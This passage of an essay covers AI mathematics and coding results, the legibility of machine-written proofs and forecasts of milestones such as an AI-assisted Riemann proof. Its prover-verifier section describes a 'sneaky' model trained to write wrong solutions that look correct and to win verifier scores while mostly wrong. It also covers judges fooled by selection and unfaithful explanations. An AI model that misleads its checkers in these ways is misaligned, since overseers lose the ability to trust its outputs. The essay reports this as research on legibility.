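Repetition also matters. Go players improved in the opening, which they play in every game, but not in the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. If the same is true elsewhere, people will learn short, reusable techniques much sooner than long arguments built for a single theorem. FunSearch's symmetry and the inequality that Lamzouri found in the August result about zeros are closer to reusable techniques. The central construction of the Riemann proof looks more specific to one theorem, at least until mathematicians find other uses for it.

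Even a useful idea may not spread. In an experiment in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, people solved a planning task after seeing the previous person's solution. An algorithm's solution helped the people who saw it directly, but the benefit soon disappeared for those who came later. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) found that people kept passing on a machine's strategy when they could learn it and it had a clear advantage. Go openings meet both conditions, since anyone can memorise one and the player who uses it wins more games. The advantage of a new method in mathematics may not be clear until someone uses it to prove something else.

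The ring attack is a greater worry for software than for formal proofs. A system with serious blind spots can still produce a correct proof, because Lean's kernel checks each one. But a program's tests don't cover every input, so an attacker can search the untested ones for an input that makes the program fail, just as the program that beat KataGo searched for unusual positions. So a system that writes better code than experts on average may still write code that a much weaker programmer can break into.

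## Can AI systems be trained to give solutions people can follow?

Go players learned from programs that nobody had trained to explain their moves. Developers could train a system to write solutions that people can follow, but most training for proofs and code rewards only correctness.

### Why correct solutions can be hard to read

When the reward depends only on whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof, a valid proof of ten lines gets the same reward as a valid proof of a thousand, so training doesn't favour proofs that are shorter or explain more. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Seed-Prover, which learned to prove theorems through reinforcement learning. Its proof of the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad runs to 4,357 lines of Lean, 16 times as long as the version in ordinary language. AlphaProof's training does favour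 proofs with fewer steps, because it loses a point for each one, but its reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow them.

Training can also make solutions in ordinary language harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic problems and rewarded only the final answer (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). The model became much more accurate, but it began solving each question in several ways. Later in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

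The evidence from larger models is less clear. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning that 12 open models had written before giving their answers. They showed weaker models increasingly long portions of each piece and recorded how often those models then solved the problem. The score is the average of these success rates. For example, if a weaker model succeeds 20% of the time after reading a third of the reasoning, 40% after two thirds and 90% after all of it, the reasoning scores 50%.

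More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped weaker models less (a correlation of −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was also among the most accurate. The researchers compared different models instead of following one through training, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning caused the pattern. People may also find different things helpful than the weaker models did.

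### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions readable with a prover-verifier game. The prover, a large language model, has a helpful role, in which it should write correct solutions, and a sneaky role, in which it should write wrong solutions that look right. The verifier, a much smaller language model, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Unlike Lean's kernel, this verifier can be wrong, but the researchers know the right answers and use them to set the rewards.

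Each round has two stages. First the small verifier trains on correct and wrong solutions, including ones that the prover wrote in earlier rounds, until it gives the correct ones higher scores. Then the prover trains against it. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role, with its own score included in the average. The prover's reward is

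R = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution suits the role

R = −V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution doesn't suit the role

R = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

Suppose the prover writes four solutions, and the verifier's scores average 2.

| Solution | Score | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong but plausible | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct but confusing | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
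| Obviously wrong | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Ordinary RLVR would give the "correct but confusing" solution full reward, but this method penalises it, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that a weaker model can recognise as correct.

The sneaky prover makes it harder to get a high score through style alone. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution contained the false equation 5 × 9 = 36. A later one gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Its multiplication is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake. The verifier trains on such solutions in its next round, which makes the same trick less likely to work again.

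The verifier was initially trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a tenth of that, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't get better at resisting sneaky solutions, and the helpful prover's solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that different settings would have fixed both problems.

### What readability cost

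In the main human test, 75 people made about 16,000 judgments of solutions, again with 45 seconds for each. They judged faster and more accurately as the helpful prover went through more rounds of training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as they had been before the training, and it was considerably better at arithmetic.

The model trained to write solutions people can follow was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the scores at 60% and 80% respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggested avoiding it by letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to rewrite the solution for readers.

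Kim and Lee tested that idea. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier would accept them. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer.

| Model | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

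The translator barely reduced accuracy, but its advantage over the ordinary game is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the ordinary game reduced accuracy far less in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. Kim and Lee note that their version of the ordinary game didn't let the model reason before writing its solution. They didn't test the translations on people, though they observed that the text became shorter and better organised.

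### Training a model to shorten proofs

Gu and colleagues built ProofOptimizer, a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers that shortens proofs in Lean. They needed no human examples of shortened proofs, because Lean can check whether a new version is valid and a computer can count its length. If x is the original proof, y is the new one and |x| is the length of x in tokens, the reward in reinforcement learning is

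R = (|x| − |y|) / |x|

when y is valid and no longer than x, and 0 otherwise. Cutting a proof from 200 tokens to 50 earns 0.75.

The largest reductions came from a version trained by expert iteration. It made at least 64 attempts to shorten each proof, kept the shortest valid result, and started again from that. It did this for eight rounds on the two larger collections below. The researchers allowed many more attempts for the Olympiad proofs.

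| Proofs written by AI systems | Average length before | Average length after | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 proofs of mostly school-level problems | 334 tokens | 75 tokens | 88% |
| 75 proofs of Putnam problems | 1,468 tokens | 811 tokens | 57% |
| 4 proofs from the 2025 Olympiad | 22,665 tokens | 11,737 tokens | 50% |

Longer proofs shrank by a smaller percentage, although readers need the most help with them. Even after shortening, the Olympiad proofs averaged more than 11,000 tokens.

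### When shorter is less clear

One of the school-level problems gives three equations:

3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9 and a + b + 3c = 19

The task is to prove that abc = −56. The original proof, which has 214 tokens, subtracts the first equation from the second to get b = a + 6, and from the third to get c = a + 11. Substituting both into the first equation gives a = −4, so b = 2 and c = 7, and the product is −56. The Lean code is clumsy and repetitive, but a patient reader could learn from it how to solve the equations.

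ProofOptimizer's version has 11 tokens after the statement of the theorem:

```lean
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

The command `linarith` searches for a combination of the equations that gives a = −4, and `nlinarith` searches similarly but can also multiply facts together. The proof is easy to read as code, but b = 2 and c = 7 never appear in it, and the reader doesn't see how to find a because Lean's automatic commands do that reasoning.

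A short proof can also be clear. Adding the three equations gives 5(a + b + c) = 25, so a + b + c = 5. Subtracting this from each equation gives 2a = −8, 2b = 4 and 2c = 14. This is simpler than the original proof and uses the symmetry of the equations, so a reader could apply the same trick to four equations with four unknowns. A reward for brevity wouldn't favour it over the 11-token version.

Shortening still helps when it removes steps that do nothing. Most of the shortened proofs also ran faster, but some ran much slower. One original proof used a quick test to eliminate 69 of 71 cases and searched only the other two, while the shortened version dropped the test and searched all 71. When Gu and colleagues selected proofs by how little work Lean had to do, the slow versions disappeared and the school-level proofs averaged 96 tokens instead of 75. Researchers can therefore use the method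 to select for any quality that a computer can measure, but nobody has a formula for how well a proof explains its theorem.

There is some evidence that shorter proofs are easier for models to learn from. In a test by Gu and colleagues, a model trained on shortened proofs scored about 2% higher on school-level problems than one trained on the originals. They didn't run a similar test with people.

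### Explanations that persuade without being faithful

A model trained to write convincing explanations may learn to convince people of things that are false. Kirchner and colleagues trained their sneaky prover to write convincing wrong solutions. In a pilot study with ten people, these became harder to spot over successive training rounds, though the participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may have contributed. The researchers also rewarded the prover only for the small verifier's score, without checking the answer. In early rounds, it learned to get high scores while fewer than 20% of its answers were correct.

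A judge can be misled without anyone intending it. Reddy M and Karmakar asked one language model to write programs that would fool another model acting as judge, but this failed to raise the judge's scores. When they instead picked from many honest attempts, they could find programs that the judge rated far above their real quality. A company that generates a hundred explanations and publishes the most convincing one could make the same mistake.

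An explanation can also give the right answer without describing how the model found it. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, so a translation could replace the solver's whole argument and still count as faithful.

An unfaithful explanation is less of a problem in mathematics, because people can check the explanation itself. The argument that starts with a + b + c = 5 isn't faithful to either Lean proof, but each of its steps is true and together they prove the theorem. A reader who follows it learns a real reason why abc = −56. A developer could reward a model for explanations whose steps Lean accepts.

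Kim and colleagues did something similar in their chess experiment. They first taught a model to write its analysis in a fixed format, so that a program could pick out each claim and compare it with a chess engine's analysis. After this training, 32% of the follow-up moves the model predicted matched the engine's. That share fell to 18% when they rewarded only the chosen move, but rose to 38% when they also rewarded correct claims.

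Checking every claim doesn't guarantee a good explanation. "2a + 2b is even because 2a is even" joins two true statements, but the first doesn't follow from the second alone, since 2a + 1 is odd. Lean could reveal the problem only if someone turned "because" into a general claim, such as that adding any number to an even number gives an even number. An explanation can also leave out the hardest step even if every statement in it is true.

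Faithfulness matters more when people want to understand a particular proof or program, as the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code showed. A programmer changing a sorting routine could make a serious mistake by relying on a correct explanation of a different routine.

### What people could learn from each method

Most of these experiments measured something closer to the first two levels of learning (knowing that a solution is correct and following its steps) than to the last two (understanding why it works and using the idea elsewhere).

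| Method | What the researchers tested | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | Whether people could tell if a solution was correct | The first, for school arithmetic |
| Separate translator | Final answers and a small model's scores | Might help with the first two, but untested on people |
| Proof shortening | Length, running time and use in training models | The first, by making checking faster |
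| Rewards for checkable claims | Accuracy of claims in chess and arithmetic | Might help with the second, but untested on people |

None of these experiments tested whether people could learn from research-level results. Schut and colleagues came closer to measuring real learning when they taught chess grandmasters with positions from AlphaZero, but they selected the positions and didn't train AlphaZero to explain its moves.

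A developer could aim for the highest level by rewarding explanations that help a weaker model solve a different problem that needs the same idea. This would go further than Roytburg and colleagues' measure, in which the weaker model only has to finish the same problem. The reward would help people only if they learned from the same explanations as the weaker model. Kirchner and colleagues found, to their surprise, that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check, but they tested this only on school arithmetic.

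## How well were these advances forecast?

Most people who gave a date or a probability for these results expected them later than they happened. A few were close, and some of those had an at least partly correct theory of how the results would be achieved.

### Olympiad gold by 2025

In November 2021, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky each estimated the chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in one of the next four years. Christiano put it at 8%, and put the chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests at 4% (Christiano 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as 16%.

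Christiano calculated in advance how much the result should count, using probabilities of 8% for himself and 16% for Yudkowsky that an AI system would win gold. A gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit, while any other result would earn Christiano log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold, or Christiano 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky without one. Christiano later added that it would be reasonable to change one's mind much less, because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

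The gold-level scores came in July 2025. Commenters disagreed about whether OpenAI's result met the exact terms, but Yudkowsky's estimate was clearly closer. Still, he hadn't called gold likely either.

The event to which Christiano gave a 4% chance did not happen, partly because of how he defined the hardest problem. His rule normally chose problem 6, but switched to problem 3 if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025, the hardest problem was the only one that neither OpenAI nor Google solved.

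He had also warned that gold was a noisy target, since in some years a machine might win it by solving easy or mechanical problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reached a similar view after the event. The five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI system had solved.

*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bolder forecast from 2023, an even-odds bet against Michael Vassar that implies a probability above 50%. While the bet was still open, the bettor explained that winning gold would be a straightforward use of AlphaZero's method. In this account, the missing part had been a network to suggest promising steps in a proof, and language models had become good enough to do that.

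### Surveys, and predictions that came too early

Broad surveys did worse. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine-learning researchers. Their median estimates were that AI would match the best Putnam contestants around 2050 and would routinely find and prove publishable theorems around 2060. In 2025 DeepSeek reported a score above the best human's on a Putnam exam. The researchers were much closer on programming, where they expected AI to write simple algorithms, such as a sorting routine, by the mid-2020s. Language models could do this a few years sooner.

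In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely an AI was to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, put the chance at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. In late 2025, fewer than a quarter of the experts on another panel expected AI to saturate the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. Epoch declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

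Some forecasts expected advances far too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true. The theorem prediction came true in 1996 if one counts the Robbins problem, an algebra question that a program settled that year. Otherwise, it arguably took until 2026.

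The same forecaster can be too optimistic at one time and too cautious at another. In December 2025, *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* admitted that an earlier post asking whether AlphaEvolve was the start of AI improving itself now looked "over-bullish". It also predicted that AI would genuinely solve open problems within a couple of years. OpenAI's model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture five months later.

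Christian Szegedy, whose 2020 paper argued for systems that teach themselves by formalizing mathematics, first expected a superhuman AI mathematician by 2029, then moved the date up to 2026. The 2026 date was about right for proving precisely stated conjectures, but too early for a mathematician that also decides what is worth studying.

### Odds on the Millennium problems

People have bet on the Millennium problems for years, mostly on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Manifold, where traders use play money. On Metaculus, clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* covered solutions before July 2025. isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) covered the next solution, whenever it came. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* also counted human solutions. The Manifold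 prices below appeared beside Manifold's *Which Millenium Problems will be among the last 3 to be solved?* in February 2026. Understanding AI reported the superforecasters' estimate.

| Event | Forecasters | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one before July 2025 | Metaculus | 1% | Did not happen |
| Someone solves another before 2028 | Metaculus | 58% | Happened in 2026 |
| AI solves the next one | Metaculus, November 2025 | 38% | Happened |
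| Someone solves one in 2026 | Manifold, February 2026 | 8% | Happened |
| AI solves one by the end of 2028 | Manifold, February 2026 | 27% | Happened in 2026 |
| Someone solves an additional one by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | 10% | Happened |

The outcomes here are based on the Lean checks of the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. A question tied to the Clay Institute's prize can't resolve until 2028 at the earliest, because the institute requires a two-year wait.

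One group of Metaculus users gave a 58% chance of a solution before 2028. They were more optimistic than another group there, which in November 2025 expected the next solution in September 2031.

The table also makes the forecasters look worse than they were. Events given a probability of 8% should happen about one time in twelve, but the table leaves out the 8% forecasts for events that didn't happen. The rows aren't independent either, because one year of fast AI progress was enough to make several of the forecasts miss.

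### The Riemann hypothesis and 2035

After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that "Forecasters still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". This is roughly accurate, but the forecast wasn't about AI. thezvi reproduces Metaculus' estimate from just before the announcement and says it was in the 2040s as recently as July.

The likely source is the Metaculus question "When will the Riemann Hypothesis be resolved?", which the site lists beside *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021). In late 2025, the 65 forecasters on the Riemann question had a median of April 2044 for a resolution by anyone, human or machine, and the middle half of their distribution ran from June 2030 to February 2075.

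The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is easy to confuse with this. Its median was August 2035 in a 2025 copy. The question covers any Millennium problem, and requires the AI system to work on its own and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's proof doesn't meet those terms because he guided Claude.

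A median from a few dozen people is also weak evidence of what informed people thought. As thezvi points out, many of them don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. On a different Metaculus question, 21 forecasters expected the hypothesis to stand until December 2059.

Specialists' forecasts were no closer. About five weeks before the announcement, Tao suggested 2050. Alpöge himself had thought he had decades, according to Hindustan Times. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that when Anthropic's researchers asked Claude in August to attempt the hypothesis, it quickly gave up and turned to the related question about zeros. Anthropic said then that it didn't expect the techniques behind the result on zeros to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. It may have been right, since Alpöge traces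 the November proof to Stepanov's method.

Someone also asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Its biggest mistake, which it later recognised, was not considering that someone might be asking because a proof already existed. This lapse was strange because AI systems had become very good at forecasting by 2026. One won the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

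### Who was right for the right reason

People who expected AlphaZero's method to work on proofs anticipated AlphaProof quite well. But the gold-level systems of 2025 were general language models that didn't use Lean. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". He credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation per problem.

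The 2023 bettor and Szegedy were right, at least loosely, that training on the model's own attempts would matter, but they were less accurate about the form it would take. The results of 2026 don't yet confirm their forecasts, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed how much self-training contributed.

Other forecasters relied on test scores and needed no theory of training. Just before the 2025 Olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* pointed to AlphaProof's result from the previous year and noted that general language models could already solve two of six problems on a similar American contest. Winning gold required only a small improvement on those results. Test scores are much less useful for forecasting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knew how hard an unsolved problem was relative to the test questions. FrontierMath, for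 example, measures how well a model answers questions with known answers, and no score on it corresponds to being able to prove the hypothesis.

Tao's record is mixed. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, from December 2025, he predicted that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and settle thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile. OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts ten months later looked much like the start of this. But he was thinking of breadth, and was surprised by the depth of work on single problems, such as one tackled by 10,000 agents and another by an expert working with Claude.

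The best-timed bet was made in December 2024, when Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Schwartz won with six weeks to spare, but that doesn't show he had a good reason for choosing the date. Litt's side looked like a good bet at the time, because almost anyone would have put the chance far below 50%.

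Traders in a tiny Manifold market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, deserve some credit for predicting that any proof would most likely come from people and AI working together. In February 2026 they gave that outcome 20%, AI alone 3%, people alone under 2% and no proof 75%.

### What forecasters expect next

In the week after the Riemann proof, the chance implied by real-money markets that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. thezvi calls this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% had been too low. He also considers the 16% chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026 too high, and the odds for 2029 and later too low. The rise was a response to one event, which provides little evidence about P versus NP in particular.

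The closest thing to a dated forecast for fully autonomous research is the Metaculus median of 2035, which predates all of the 2026 results. In a March interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Tao argued that hybrids of people and AI would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer" (Patel, in *Terence Tao*). The Riemann proof fits that prediction, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof fits it less well because people mostly managed the search and the agents supplied the mathematics.

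New theory is harder to forecast because it is hard to say what would count. Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* is about the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and its median forecast in January 2025 was May 2030. But the date depends as much on the journal's policy as on the mathematics. Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist, expects judgment about which results matter to become the scarce skill as proofs become easier to produce (Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*). His argument depends on AI remaining worse than people at such judgment, which he doesn't try to show.

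Two forecasts concern other fields. Martin Bridson of the Clay Institute expects scientific breakthroughs that researchers had thought decades away to arrive much sooner, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. Tao warns in Prospect's *Meet the ‘Mozart of maths’* of a major outage of the internet or the banks in the next year or so, because breaking into a secure server is "quite similar to solving a difficult math problem". The comparison is a good one because an attacker finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, which is rarely possible in laboratory science.

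### Whether success stops where checking stops

Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. A system that did AI research well could help build a better one, which would do the research better still. He and others had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. The number theorist Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet" (Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*). However, such warnings apply most naturally to a system that finds the proof by itself, and this one had Alpöge's help.

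*Understanding AI* raises the opposite possibility, that the ability to solve such problems "doesn't generalize very far" beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. AI could then prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The Riemann project provides some evidence for this. Claude helped find a proof that Lean accepts, but when Alpöge asked it to write the argument in words, it produced 250,000 pages that he called an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'". The length of the proof may explain part of that failure. METR's finding that models improved on checkable work but designed no useful new tests of AI systems also supports this possibility.

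Patel gives a deeper reason why checking might be the limit. Copernicus's model, which put the planets in circular orbits around the Sun, predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred model. A system rewarded for accurate predictions would have rejected the better idea. The Sun-centred model became clearly more accurate only decades later, when Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses.

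AI research lies between these cases. A program can measure how fast a model trains or how well it scores, so much of the work is testable in Yudkowsky's sense, but the tests can take a lot of computing. AlphaProof practised on 80 million statements. If checking one attempt at each had required training a small model on one chip for a day, the checks alone would have used a thousand times as much computing as AlphaProof's main self-training stage. AI researchers therefore can't test every idea the way Lean checks every attempted proof.

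The disagreement is also about how much of the research is testable, because the untestable part limits the overall speed-up, as it does for software releases. If 70% of the work is testable and AI makes that part ten times as fast, research goes only 2.7 times as fast. Even if the testable part took no time, the speed-up would stop at 3.3. If 95% of the work is testable, the limit is 20. Someone who thinks that choosing directions and interpreting results make up a third of AI research should therefore expect a useful acceleration, but a much less dramatic one than someone who puts their share at a twentieth has reason to expect.

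Tasks that are slow to check can sometimes be made fast to check. A forecast about next year takes a year to resolve, but developers of forecasting systems can give a model only information from before some past date, ask it about events that have since happened, and score it immediately. Progress therefore need not stop wherever checking is slow today. However, this method requires a record of past answers, and no such record exists for whether a new mathematical theory will prove useful.
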